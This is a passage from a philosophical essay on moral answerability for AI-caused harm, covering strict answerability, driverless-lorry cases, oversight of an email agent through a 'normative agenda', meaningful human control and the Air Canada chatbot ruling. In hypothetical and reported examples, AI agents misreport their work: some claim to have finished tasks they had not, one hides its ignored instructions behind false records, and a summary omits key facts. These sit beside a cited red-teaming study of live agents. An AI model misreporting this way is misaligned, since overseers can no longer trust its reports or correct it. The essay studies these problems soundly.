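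This explains why he should be kind to them. It explains less well why they may insist on an answer, or why he has to speak about his own conduct when the witness need only report what she saw. David Enoch argues instead that the driver is not responsible just after the accident but ought to take responsibility by an act of will. Philosophers who prefer one of these explanations to Kiener's may still agree that the driver owes the parents an answer if they ask for one. They disagree with Kiener about whether owing an answer amounts to being responsible for the death, which is partly a dispute about what "responsible" means.

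### What the law contributes

The word "strict" comes from the law, and Kiener credits the legal philosopher R. A. Duff with the idea that answerability can be strict. Duff treats responsibility as having to answer and separates it from liability, which for him covers blame as well as conviction. He also holds that what a person must answer for depends on what she was obliged to see to beforehand. So the lorry driver answers as a driver, and the parents are entitled to ask about his speed and his brakes but not his religion.

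On Duff's view, responsibility in everyday life is usually strict. Someone who accidentally treads on a friend's glasses is expected to explain and apologise. Criminal courts normally require more, because the prosecution has to prove both the act and the guilty state of mind before the defendant has anything to answer. Levy's example of a subway passenger who says "Sorry, I lost my balance" shows how little may separate Duff from a defender of control. Levy takes this as a denial that there was anything to be responsible for, whereas Duff would take it as a perfectly good answer.

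Strict answerability differs from strict liability, though the two are easily confused. English drug law has contained both. Under strict liability, someone found with a controlled drug was once guilty even if she had no reason to suspect what it was. Later legislation allowed her to escape conviction by showing that she neither believed nor suspected, nor had reason to suspect, that she had a controlled drug. She still had to explain herself, so she remained strictly answerable though no longer strictly liable. Lawyers call this requirement to prove one's innocence a reverse burden of proof. Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, draws on such rules to argue that philosophers can learn about moral responsibility from the law, as well as lawyers from philosophy.

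Under strict liability, proof that the driver took great care would not affect whether he had to pay or be punished. Under strict answerability, that proof is his main answer, and it protects him from blame. The parents would need a separate argument to claim compensation.

Duff's account makes responsibility a relation to particular people. Baum and colleagues report an analysis by Kiener that makes this precise, using a scheme devised by the early twentieth-century American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. In Hohfeld's scheme, a power is the ability to change someone's legal or moral position. He confusingly called being exposed to such a power a liability, which here has nothing to do with paying compensation.

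The parents' standing to question the driver is a power in Hohfeld's sense, and they may leave it unused if they never want to hear from him. A journalist who rings the driver's doorbell has no such power, so the driver has an immunity against the journalist.

### Shoemaker's objection

Shoemaker, who separated answerability from accountability, denies that the driver is answerable for the death, because it does not reflect the driver's judgment. On his view, a harm reflects a person's judgment if she still endorses her reason for acting as she did, or if it makes sense for her to review and change how she makes decisions. The driver never had a reason for hitting a pedestrian, and he has nothing to change, since he would be right to drive the same way tomorrow.

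If answering means giving reasons, it is hard to see how the blameless driver could answer. The parents ask "Why did you do it?" and the driver has no reason to give for their child's death. *Strict Moral Answerability* ends by responding to the charge that its central idea is a contradiction in terms.

Shoemaker's more precise argument, as Baum and colleagues report it, is that a person can answer for her conduct only if she had access to the reasons against it. Access requires both the ability to respond to reasons and an opportunity to respond to these reasons in the situation she was in. The driver had the ability but no opportunity, because there was nothing to respond to before the child ran out and no time to respond afterwards.

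Kiener accepts that answering requires both ability and opportunity, but he distinguishes two kinds of opportunity. One is the chance to notice a reason and act on it at the moment of action, which the driver lacked. The other, which he had, is the chance to take meaningful precautions against a type of harm beforehand, such as having the brakes serviced, sleeping properly before a long journey and watching the pavement. People take such precautions because collisions kill people, so a driver who takes them is already responding to the reason against killing a child.

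This is a good reply to the claim that the driver had no contact with the relevant reasons. It also gives him something to tell the parents, since he can explain what he did to avoid hitting anyone even though he cannot justify hitting the child.

### Whether control has come back

Shoemaker could fairly respond that "the chance to take precautions" is itself a kind of control. If so, the driver would not be an example of answerability without control.

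The driver's answerability does not depend on control over the death, which he could neither direct nor prevent once the child was in the road. He could have prevented it by staying at home, but that is true of anyone who has an accident while travelling. His precautions affected only his general risk of hitting somebody. To be answerable, he did not need to foresee this accident, only to know that lorries kill people, as every driver does.

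A defender of the control condition may now say that the driver is answerable only for how he managed the risk, which he managed well. That position is coherent, but it doesn't account for the parents' claim on him. Suppose that two drivers with the same habits take the same care on the same day, and only one of them hits a child. Only that driver has to face the parents, yet if drivers answered only for their precautions, the parents would be equally entitled to question the other man. The death gives them a right to question the driver who hit their child, even though most of what he can tell them is about his precautions.

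Answerability does seem to require some influence over the risk, however. Imagine that a haulage company puts a woman in a driverless lorry whose steering wheel is connected to nothing, and has her sign a contract obliging her to guard against collisions. She can't brake, steer or report a fault. If the lorry kills someone, it would be strange to say that she failed in an obligation, because nobody can be obliged to do what she has no means of doing. She can still be asked why she took the job, and the company why it offered it. Kiener's reply to Shoemaker implies the same, since the woman never had a chance to take precautions. Duff also requires a minimum of control, so a man whom others throw through a shop window does not have to answer to the shopkeeper for breaking it.

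Strict answerability therefore requires only that a person could have done something beforehand to make that type of harm less likely, not that she could control or foresee the particular outcome. How much she must have been able to do depends on what counts as a "meaningful" precaution, and the lorry driver's case doesn't help much to settle that, because he could do a great deal. The question is pressing in an AI-run organization, where a director who can rewrite the software's instructions and watch what changes is roughly in the driver's position, while one who receives a quarterly summary and can only resign is closer to the woman with the disconnected wheel.

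### Carol, Dan and the driverless lorry

Suppose now that software is driving the lorry when it hits a pedestrian. No single person has the driver's role. Engineers wrote the algorithms, testers simulated unusual conditions, designers chose which warnings the user would see, and the user relied on all their work. Kiener looks for people who caused the harm and had a duty to guard against it. For simplicity, he considers only Carol, the lead engineer of a self-driving vehicle's software, and Dan, its user. Neither is to blame, and Kiener varies how their contributions combine.

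| How the causes combine | Carol's part | Dan's part | Who must answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either alone would have caused the crash | Despite rigorous testing, an anomaly in her software makes the vehicle accelerate | His settings also make it accelerate, which he does not know | Both |
| One caused it and the other would have done so otherwise | Her backup system would have malfunctioned and made the vehicle accelerate | A glitch in his settings makes it accelerate first | Dan |
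| Neither alone would have caused it | Her software takes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road and speeds up | His new fuel-saving tyres have less grip on a wet road | Both |

Philosophers call the first pattern symmetric overdetermination. It tempts each party to blame the other, whose conduct alone would have caused the crash. Kiener resists this by borrowing Michael Zimmerman's distinction between being fully responsible and being solely responsible. Two assassins whose bullets hit the same victim at the same moment are both fully responsible for the death, and the presence of one does not excuse the other. On this view, a person's responsibility does not shrink when others are also responsible, however many there are.

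This depends on saying that both Carol and Dan caused the crash. If causing something means making the difference to whether it happens, then neither of them caused the crash, and neither is answerable. That seems to me to count against this theory of causation more than against the verdict, because somebody certainly caused the crash.

The second pattern comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who imagined a neuroscientist ready to interfere with a man's brain if he showed any sign of not doing what the neuroscientist wanted. The man does it on his own, so the neuroscientist never interferes. Kiener treats Carol in the same way. She can truthfully say that her system did not cause the crash, so only Dan owes the pedestrian an answer for it. This is right about the crash, but it could easily be misused to excuse Carol from answering for her backup, which is still faulty and which the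 next user will rely on. Kiener allows that the neuroscientist may be responsible for other things, such as lying in wait, and Carol can presumably be asked about the backup even though it harmed nobody this time.

In the third pattern, which Kiener thinks is the most common with AI, each contribution was necessary and neither was sufficient. The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that in such cases a person is responsible only for the part of the outcome that she caused. Kiener objects that partly causing an outcome differs from causing part of it. If it takes two assassins' bullets to kill a victim, the death can't be divided between them, and each assassin helped to cause all of it. So Carol and Dan each answer for the whole crash.

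Kiener accepts Bernstein's broader principle that responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution, but as she points out, theories of causation differ on how to measure that contribution. If causing is a transfer of energy, Carol and Dan contribute less in the third pattern than in the first, where each does enough alone to cause the crash. If causing is making a difference, they contribute more in the third, because without either of them the crash would not have happened. Kiener concludes that degrees of contribution cannot settle who is answerable, since a person either is or isn't. They might affect how strong a person's obligation to answer is, and whom it is right to ask first.

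### Too many people to ask

The discussion so far has involved two people, but real systems involve hundreds. On Kiener's account, everyone who develops or uses an AI system shares a general obligation to guard against its normal risks, such as a car hitting a pedestrian, a hiring algorithm discriminating against applicants or a medical system misdiagnosing patients. People also have more specific obligations that follow from their roles. Engineers must build in fail-safes, testers must try unusual situations, and users must stay within the prescribed limits and be ready to take over. Executives must ensure that commercial goals do not displace safety. Since a small causal contribution is enough to make someone answerable, many of these people will be answerable for any one accident. Kiener calls this responsibility abundance and thinks it describes AI better than the responsibility gap does.

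The same condition applies to the letting agency. Its director put the software into use, and if her role obliges her to guard against unfair refusals, she is answerable for its refusal of this nurse. Judgment-based answerability covered only her choice of system and her tolerance of mistakes. The nurse still will not learn why the software refused her, just as the parents do not learn why their child had to die.

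Kiener assumes the general obligation without arguing for it, and the size of the crowd depends on it. Someone who drew the dashboard icons helped develop the vehicle, but it is not obvious that she was obliged to guard against collisions. If she was not, the crowd is smaller than he suggests. The causal clause also applies less clearly to testers and regulators than to Carol. They contribute to an accident mostly by failing to catch something, and Kiener sets aside how his view handles omissions. As he notes, dropping the causal clause would make the abundance even greater, because it would bring in people who had a relevant obligation but no part in causing the harm.

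Abundance creates a dilemma, since holding so many people answerable is not feasible but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. In the responsibility gap, people lack something they want, whereas here, as Kiener puts it, "we cannot use what we have". A victim may hardly notice the difference. If a vehicle that four hundred people helped to build kills a child, the parents might in theory receive four hundred letters, each from someone saying she did her best. They are more likely to receive none, because each of the four hundred has reason to think somebody else will write.

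The second half of the dilemma looks easier to escape than the first. Choosing people at random would be unjust, but there can be good reasons to begin with one person. She may know more, be able to change the system, or have had a stronger obligation. Baum and colleagues therefore treat abundance as a problem of governance. They ask in what order people should demand answers when several parties each owe a full one, and they think this is tractable because the responsibility already exists. This seems right, provided that someone sets the order before the accident. Afterwards, every party will have an argument for starting elsewhere. Someone could also volunteer. Kiener suggests that a person who declares that she takes responsibility gives others permission to hold her answerable, so they do her no injustice by singling her out.

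### Whether anyone still needs blame

All this matters only if it would be bad for nobody to be responsible, and some philosophers doubt that it would be. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026), a paper on governing groups of humans and AI agents, calls these doubters deflationists and contrasts them with fatalists, who think the responsibility gap exists and nobody can close it.

John Danaher's doubt starts from tragic choices, in which every option wrongs somebody or sacrifices something important. Doctors who must decide which patient gets the last bed carry the burden of that choice afterwards. Danaher argues that letting autonomous machines make some of these decisions can be an advantage, because then nobody has to carry the burden. He welcomes such responsibility gaps only in some cases. Peter Königs asks the people who worry about gaps to explain what is bad about them. He examines the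 fears that gaps would have harmful consequences and that autonomous weapons would violate the rules of conduct in war, and thinks neither shows gaps to be a serious problem.

Strict answerability offers a reply to Königs, because a driver who dismisses the child's death wrongs the parents even if no bad consequences follow and no war is going on. The parents would suffer something similar if a driverless lorry killed their child and nobody would speak to them. Strict answerability works less well against Danaher. A hospital that let a machine allocate its last bed would still owe an answer to the family of the patient who didn't get it, so its staff would not escape the burden entirely. But they would be explaining why they used the machine, which may be easier to live with than explaining why they chose one patient over another. The family might also find this easier to accept, or they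 might feel that the hospital had arranged for nobody to have made the choice.

Those who want responsibility gaps closed may object that answers aren't enough and that people still need someone to blame. Kiener replies that a gap exists only where responsibility is needed as well as missing, so his opponents have to show that people would still need blame once they had a workable and fair practice of answering to one another. Such a practice would express respect, build trust and encourage care, and he doubts that blame would serve any further purpose. He doesn't rule blame out, however, and if the driver's answer reveals that he was looking at his phone, the parents may blame him.

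The lorry driver's case supports this, since few people think that anything is missing if nobody blames a driver who did nothing wrong. The challenge is less persuasive for the driverless lorry. The challenge concerns what people would need once a feasible and just practice of answering existed, but nobody yet knows how to make such a practice both feasible and just, which is the dilemma of abundance. Until somebody does, people who say they need more than answers may mean that they haven't had any. A driver who has bad luck once also differs from a company whose thousands of lorries will, by its own estimates, kill several people every year. Even if the company met all its obligations and its lorries are safer than human drivers, the victims' families could reasonably ask who decided that this number of deaths was acceptable, and what that person would do if the number turned out to be higher.

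## The email agent: answering for the instructions instead of each decision

A family that asks a lorry company who accepted a certain number of deaths is asking about a decision somebody made beforehand, and about what that person did as the deaths mounted, rather than about any one collision. Baum and colleagues think that people who use AI agents owe answers of this kind. In their example, the leader of a research group hands her professional correspondence to an AI agent, which sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, turns down unimportant requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It deals with dozens of items an hour from students, collaborators, journalists and administrators.

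One week the agent turns down several meetings, each for a good reason. The slot has gone, or the leader does not know the person asking, or the topic is marginal. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the diary, so the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision. One student gradually loses touch with the leader altogether. The leader considers looking after students one of her most important duties, and she would have objected to the pattern as soon as she saw it, though perhaps not to any single refusal. The agent also forwards an unpublished manuscript whenever a colleague has a decent reason to see it, until half a dozen people have a copy, though she wanted to keep it confidential.

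### An agenda instead of approvals

If the leader approved every message, the agent would be only a drafting tool. If she looked only at totals, she might see that it had turned down thirty meetings this month, which is what she wanted it to do. Baum and colleagues call both methods reactive oversight, because the human responds to what the system has done. They think reactive oversight is still useful but is not enough for software that takes many small steps on its own.

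Baum and colleagues borrow from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise automated machinery. In Sheridan's account, a supervisor plans the task, teaches it to the machine, monitors the machine, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to do well for long, because attention drifts and people get used to anomalies. Baum and colleagues therefore put most of the leader's effort into the stages before and after the agent acts.

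Managers already treat human staff this way. A good secretary would pick up from working in the group that students come first, and if the leader had doubts, she could ask him whether he saw why it mattered. An AI agent has not absorbed the customs of the workplace, and talking to it may not change how it behaves next week. So the leader has to write down much of what a secretary would have picked up. Baum and colleagues call the resulting document a normative agenda and give it four kinds of content. Hers might include the following:

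- Purposes: keep the correspondence moving and protect time for research, with supervision taking priority if the two conflict.
- Limits: the agent may turn down meetings but may not send unpublished work outside the group.
- Considerations for cases that the limits do not settle: students depend on her in a way that journalists do not.
- Escalation triggers, which tell the agent when to hand a matter back: for instance, before it refuses the same student twice in a month.

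Some of this already comes with her roles, such as confidentiality as a member of her institution and a duty to students as their supervisor. But roles can conflict, as when a student urgently needs an hour on the day a funder expects a report. Sensible defaults also have exceptions. She may normally ignore unsolicited press requests, but not one from an old collaborator. Because she cannot list every exception beforehand, she reviews what the agent did, corrects the agenda and runs the agent again.

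Reading the record teaches her about her own priorities as well as about the agent. She may never have written down that students come first because it never occurred to her that she needed to. When she sees that the manuscripts went out, she may realise that she wants a stricter rule than her institution's. She will also find cases that the agenda did not settle, and some of the people affected may disagree with how she decides them.

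### What the agenda makes her answer for

For this to work, the software must let her state the agenda as reasons, keep records that she can compare with the agenda, let her revise the agenda, and act on her revisions. Baum and colleagues make the unusual claim that these technical requirements also determine what kind of responsibility she has.

If the agent ranked requests by a score that nobody could interpret, the student could learn that he had scored 0.31 but would have nothing to dispute. If the agenda consists of reasons, he can ask why a journalist's deadline outweighed his thesis, and the leader can defend that ranking or give it up. She first owes him her reasons, and blame becomes an issue only if those reasons fail.

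Readable records matter to the student as well as to the leader. He has standing to question her because her role obliged her to protect his interests, and the collaborator whose manuscript went astray has standing too. The records have to show patterns over many messages, because he could learn little from a single refusal.

The third demand is supposed to show that her answerability is strict. Suppose a confidential draft leaks through an exchange that no earlier record suggested was risky, and inspection finds nothing in the agenda she should have written differently. Shoemaker would say she has nothing to answer for, as he says of the lorry driver. Baum and colleagues give Kiener's reply about precautions, since she had a chance to take precautions against leaks in each round of revision.

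This last step is weaker than the other two. Someone who agrees with Shoemaker could use an agent whose agenda is easy to revise and still hold that she answers only for revising it badly. The argument for strictness comes from the lorry driver case, and the software adds only an unusually clear account of her precautions.

### The student's question

When the student finally gets hold of her, he asks why she stopped seeing him. She may justify this by saying that her other commitments that week were urgent, that the agenda ranked them correctly, and that a supervisor in her position is sometimes allowed to postpone seeing students. If all of that is true, nobody did anything wrong, although he may still dispute the ranking.

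Or she may offer an excuse. She concedes that the agenda should have separated requests for supervision from routine ones, but says she could not reasonably have known the agent would lump them together. This is believable in the first week but much less so in the fourth month, because by then she has had many chances to read the records, and reading them is part of what she took on.

She might also say that her role didn't require her to guard against his exclusion, which would be plausible if he belonged to another group, or that the agent never refused him and his messages were lost somewhere else. If she can't give any of these replies, she owes him an acknowledgement or an apology, and Kiener holds that answering can require nothing more. The student can test her sincerity by finding out whether she changed the agenda.

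She has no reasons of her own for refusing a meeting at three o'clock on Tuesday, just as the letting agency's director had none for refusing the nurse. If she handed him the agent's log, she would be giving a detached report, as an eyewitness does, which Kiener distinguishes from an answer.

How much this matters depends on the harm. The student can do without an account of what the agent did on Tuesday, because he was hurt by a run of refusals, which the agenda was supposed to govern. The nurse was in a worse position, because one refusal did all the damage. A collaborator whose manuscript reached a rival in a single message would be in the same position. The leader might give him an honest and complete account of her instructions and still not explain why the agent sent that message, which is what he would most want to know.

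### Sound agendas, bad agendas and broken software

Baum and colleagues distinguish four situations, which they call constellations.

| Situation | What happens in the research group | Who answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound agenda, harm anyway | A draft leaks in a way that nobody could have anticipated | The leader, without blame |
| Negligent agenda | She forgot to mention students, or stopped reading the records | The leader, who may also deserve blame |
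| Technical failure | She put students first, but the software did not act on it | The company that provides the agent |
| Many agents or principals | Her agent and her colleagues' agents settle everyone's diary among themselves | Left open |

A principal is the person an agent acts for. The research group has one principal, and the first three situations cover most of what can happen to her.

In practice it will often be hard to tell negligence from technical failure. Suppose the student writes, "Could we have a quick word about chapter two?" and the agent does not recognise this as a request for supervision. The company can say that her instructions should have described such requests better, and she can reply that any competent secretary would have understood. Baum and colleagues cite tests by Kilov and colleagues in which language models did well on tidy moral examples but struggled to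 pick out what mattered morally when it was surrounded by irrelevant detail, and most inboxes contain a lot of such detail.

The records raise the same difficulty. The leader may have failed to read them, or the company may have supplied records that nobody could read in the time available. Baum and colleagues accept that the leader and the company can each owe the student a full answer for the same harm. The student therefore doesn't have to settle the technical dispute before asking anyone for an answer.

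European law divides the work similarly for systems it classes as high-risk. Under the AI Act, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, and the organization using it must assign competent people to do so. An organization that substantially modifies a system can legally become its provider. Baum and colleagues leave open whether writing an agenda could count as such a modification, which would give the user duties she probably thought belonged to the manufacturer.

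Baum and colleagues are not optimistic about current software, citing a study by Shapira and colleagues, who attacked live agents to find their weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so a leader who relied on such reports could inspect them every evening without discovering the failures. Baum and colleagues conclude that people should postpone using high-risk agents that cannot meet the three demands.

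### The case for control

Baum and colleagues offer the agenda as a way to achieve meaningful human control over agents, not as an alternative to it. Under that standard, a system must respond to the relevant human reasons (tracking) and lead back to a person who understands the system and her own role (tracing). They rely on a distinction between two sorts of reason that *Meaningful human control as reason‑responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) adapted from the philosophy of action.

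A proximal reason is narrow and close to the action, such as a driver's reason to brake now. A distal reason is more general and remote, such as her plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A self-driving car might slow down, merge and give way correctly and still drive in a hurry its owner never wanted. The email agent had the same defect because it responded to a full diary, a proximal reason for refusing the student, but not to the leader's commitment to her students, a distal reason against refusing so many of them.

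However, giving a system general plans is not enough to control it. The traffic psychologist John Michon divided driving into planning the trip, manoeuvring in traffic and handling the car. On his model, someone who only chooses the destination is still in control at one level. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio object that this model could count people as in control while "holding very loose reins", since their plans pass through processes they neither understand nor control. A leader who writes an agenda and never checks whether the agent follows it fits this description.

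It also matters whose reasons the system follows, and whether they are good ones. Herman Veluwenkamp argues in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (2022) that a system must track reasons that really count in favour of an action, not just whatever motivates somebody. If the leader preferred journalists because they flattered her, an agent that served this preference would not be under meaningful human control. But some moral theories hold that the same reasons apply to everyone. If so, the reasons an agent tracked would not show who was responsible for it. Baum and colleagues answer that the agenda contains reasons that apply to the leader because of her roles. Anyone might have some reason to help the student, but she has a particular one as his supervisor. They accept that this restricts their account to cases where somebody has such a role.

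The broader case for control is that losing it costs people several things, of which answers are only one. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, divide the responsibility gap into four:

- A culpability gap exists when people act wrongly but have a legitimate excuse, because the system made the outcome too hard to predict or prevent. Several people may contribute to an avoidable car crash that none of them could have foreseen.
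- A moral accountability gap exists when people can no longer explain their conduct to one another. A doctor relies on software for a diagnosis and cannot tell the patient what her reasons are.
- A public accountability gap exists when citizens cannot get officials to explain a decision. Some American states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and the contractors could not or would not say why it had made mistakes.
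- An active responsibility gap exists when the people who build or use a system do not see that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. A manager may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that their side effects are somebody else's concern.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also value answers, since the second gap is a gap in answerability under another name. They think that people who can escape blame have less incentive to be careful, victims are less likely to receive compensation, and the desire for a scapegoat may grow. Above all, they think a person can answer only if she has kept the ability to do so. The doctor must understand the software well enough to explain her use of it, and officials must understand their agency's software instead of leaving that to contractors. Making the software itself explainable is neither necessary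 nor sufficient, since engineers may be able to explain a system to a few specialists long after the event, but not to the people who had to decide whether to use it.

Tracking is supposed to make more people answerable. In 2018 an Uber test car with an operator on board killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The legal process concentrated on the operator, who could have intervened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the company chose to test unfinished technology on public roads, and that the state's authorities allowed it in order to attract technology firms. They think both bear some moral blame, at least on the face of it, and owe the victim's relatives an explanation. Tracing is supposed to ensure that these people have the abilities their responsibilities require. This should keep people from being blamed for something they had no fair chance to avoid, or from escaping blame because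 the knowledge and the motivation belonged to different people.

If the leader does not understand the agent and cannot change what it does, her answer to the student may be empty, and it may be unfair to demand one from her. This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants answerability without control.

### Whether control has gone or only moved

The leader gives up control over individual decisions. Baum and colleagues say that delegating dozens of items an hour means renouncing such control, and that a theory requiring it would produce a responsibility gap by construction. But she still decides whether to use the agent, what to tell it, how often to read the records and when to stop it. A defender of the control condition can say that control has moved to an earlier moment, and that the leader is responsible because she controlled the agenda, just as a drunk driver who can no longer brake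 in time is responsible for the crash because he controlled his drinking.

The comparison with the drunk driver holds for a leader who forgot to mention students. It fails for a leader whose agenda was sound, because the driver was at fault when he drank, whereas she did nothing wrong in writing the agenda. Her earlier control explains why anyone may ask her about the agenda, but not why the collaborator whose draft leaked has a claim on her that her other collaborators lack, since the same agenda governed all their drafts. Strict answerability explains this, for the same reason that the dead child's parents may question the driver who hit their child and not another who drove just as carefully.

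Answerability cannot depend on successful control either. In the week when the students lost out, the agent was not tracking the leader's commitment to them, so by that standard it was not under meaningful human control. If she answered only for what was under such control, her duty to answer would disappear just when the student needed it, and she would be better protected by a careless agenda than a careful one. She is answerable because she had the means to bring the agent into line, whether or not she managed it.

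Santoni de Sio and Mecacci can agree with much of this. In one example, a properly trained commander knowingly sends an unpredictable weapon on a mission and it unlawfully kills civilians. They hold him accountable and culpable because he knew he could not predict what it would do but used it anyway. So they too trace responsibility for an act that nobody steered back to an earlier decision. They would disagree with Baum and colleagues about a person who used her earlier opportunity well and had bad luck. They do not claim that such a person is culpable, and they accept that some culpability gaps are unavoidable. Baum and colleagues agree that she is not to blame but insist that she must still answer.

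So answerability for an AI agent seems to require some control beforehand, though much less than Matthias demanded. The agenda helps show how much, which the lorry driver's case left vague. She needs to be able to state her reasons to the agent, see what it did and change what it does next. If she lacks any one of these abilities, she is closer to the woman whose steering wheel is connected to nothing.

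Technical failure is a hard case for this view. Suppose the leader told the agent to put students first, but it ignored the instruction and false records hid this from her. Baum and colleagues say that the company must answer, but their claim that one harm can make both parties fully answerable suggests that she might have to answer too. That would be fair if a simple test would have exposed the problem. If nothing would have, she could have prevented the harm only by not using the agent, so she can answer only for the decision to use it. Baum and colleagues count that decision as part of her duty, since they hold that she should not use an agent she cannot oversee.

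A leader with an agenda still depends on luck, but she depends on having written down the considerations that later turn out to matter, rather than on the agent happening to behave well. Baum and colleagues admit that their approach changes where luck comes in without removing it, and they think the people affected should be able to see where that is.

### Rituals, workload and institutions

The most awkward of the several limits Baum and colleagues name is that an agenda can create an illusion of control. The leader might have a well-written agenda, a dated record of every weekly inspection and a list of revisions that would satisfy an auditor, while students still could not get an appointment. They call this oversight theatre. They say it is easier to recognise when the agenda is stated as reasons, the records show patterns over many messages, and answerability is strict, but they do not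 say that these measures prevent it. The leader remains answerable even if she has done every inspection and kept every record, so the student has someone to question, but this does not get him his supervision any sooner.

It need not come from laziness. Hill's (2026) *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* describes how competent people can produce a badly grounded decision. An analyst writes a careful assessment, an AI system summarises it accurately, a manager turns the summary into a briefing and an executive approves it. At each stage some assumption, doubt or dissent may drop out, so that the executive approves something without the grounds she would need. Hill calls the difference between the grounds she needs and those she has a formation–authorisation gap. His theory is a set of untested propositions, but it would apply readily to the email agent. A second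 AI system might prepare the leader's weekly summary and report truthfully that the agent had turned down 31 low-priority meetings without a complaint. If it left out that 19 of the requests came from students, the leader could read every word and approve a pattern she would have rejected had she known about it.

She would be tempted to rely on such summaries because the full record is long. An agent that handles forty messages an hour gets through 1,600 in a forty-hour week, and spending half a minute on each would take her more than thirteen hours. Baum and colleagues say that an unsupported person will fail at this review even if the software is sound, and that institutions must treat the time it takes as non-negotiable. Few research groups can spare a day and a half each week. She can sample the messages or rely on the escalation triggers, but both depend on her guessing beforehand what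 to look for.

The people affected need support too, and the student may not dare to complain if he will soon need a reference from her. She may also not have written all of the agenda herself. Her funder's confidentiality clause and her employer's data policy shape what she can put in it, so for some questions she will only be able to say that she had to follow their rules, and the student would need to ask the funder or the employer instead.

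Finally, Baum and colleagues leave out principals that are institutions, as well as groups of principals and agents that negotiate with one another. They say several people could share the system of agendas and records, but the analysis of responsibility does not extend so easily. Responsibility is easier to analyze in the research group because one person holds the role, writes the agenda, reads the records and owes the student an answer. In a company, lawyers might write the limits, a sales department the purposes and a supplier the escalation triggers, while an analyst reads the records and an executive signs the annual report. Baum and colleagues suggest distributed agendas, layered inspection and "federated responsibility" as directions for further work, but do not develop them.

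An AI-run organization would usually fall into the fourth constellation, since its agents deal with one another and work for a company instead of a person. Even a university that gave every group leader an email agent with the same standard agenda would come close to it. A student who wanted to know why that agenda ranked journalists above him would first have to find out who wrote it.

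## The airline chatbot: a company that answers for what no employee said

Customers who ask who wrote a company's statement are often told only that it is the company's, just as a student may learn only that a standard agenda is his university's. One customer took an airline to a tribunal over a statement made by its chatbot, not by any employee.

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, reproduces part of the reply. The chatbot told Moffatt that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply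 linked to another page of the website, where the airline's policy excluded requests made after travel.

Moffatt bought a ticket out and a ticket back, and applied for the refund on 17 November. Months of emails followed. In February 2023 Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An Air Canada representative admitted that it contained "misleading words", pointed out the link to the correct page, and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The two sides still could not agree on a refund.

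### What the tribunal decided

Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the website. It also relied on terms in its contract with passengers, but never supplied a copy. Most strikingly, it argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, this would also excuse the airline from liability for what its human staff tell customers.

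The airline gave no grounds for this claim. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took it to imply that the chatbot was, in his words, "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page.

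This settled whose statement it was, but Moffatt also had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found all five. He held that Air Canada had been careless because it had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. He did not attribute this carelessness to any person in the company, and could hardly have done so, since the airline had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked.

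He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars. Of this, $650.88 was the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fares, and the rest was interest and tribunal fees.

The winner can file the tribunal's order with the Provincial Court and enforce it like that court's own orders. Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case* compares the tribunal to Ontario's Small Claims Court, and decisions at this level do not bind other courts. A later judge may find Rivers's reasoning persuasive or ignore it. The judge could also reach the same result without it, because Rivers took his test for negligent misrepresentation from a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision. The case is weak evidence of how a court would treat a well-prepared defence, because the airline barely argued its main point.

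### Money and a reason

Moffatt wanted a partial refund from Air Canada. Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, wanted the airline to explain why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, and why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Air Canada never explained, which helped it lose the case. But the order required only payment, which a clerk could make without knowing what the dispute was about. If Air Canada had refunded the money in February 2023, nobody would have asked it for those explanations.

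In the February email, the representative acknowledged the error and mentioned a correction, which is close to what Kiener accepts as an answer from someone who has no justification. But the email came with no refund. Moffatt received money a year later but was given no reason.

It is hard to think of a reason that would have helped the airline. Its lawyers could have argued that staff wrote and checked the bereavement page, whereas nobody checked what the chatbot told customers. That would have been a strong reason to trust the page, but also to warn customers about the chatbot. The airline would then have had to explain why it gave no warning, and the true answer might have been that it had never considered the matter.

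When only a few hundred dollars are at stake, most customers would probably settle for a refund. But if a chatbot gave a passenger the wrong rule about travel documents and she missed her grandmother's funeral, a refund would be a poor substitute for an explanation of why the airline had let unchecked software advise her.

### Whether the company itself can answer

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that some organizations are agents in their own right, in addition to the people in them. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Even a thermostat arguably meets this definition. List argues that it applies literally to companies because economists cannot explain what firms do without attributing goals and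 beliefs to them. He thinks we are provisionally justified in believing that something exists if an explanation requires it. A crowd of pedestrians does not qualify, because treating the crowd as an agent explains nothing about it.

Even if a company does only what its members do, its reasons may not be theirs. List draws on formal results showing that a group's judgment on a question need not follow from its members' judgments on that question, and in extreme cases no member shares it. For example, an airline might have a rule to put a chatbot online if, and only if, it is accurate, affordable and wanted by customers, with three managers voting on each point.

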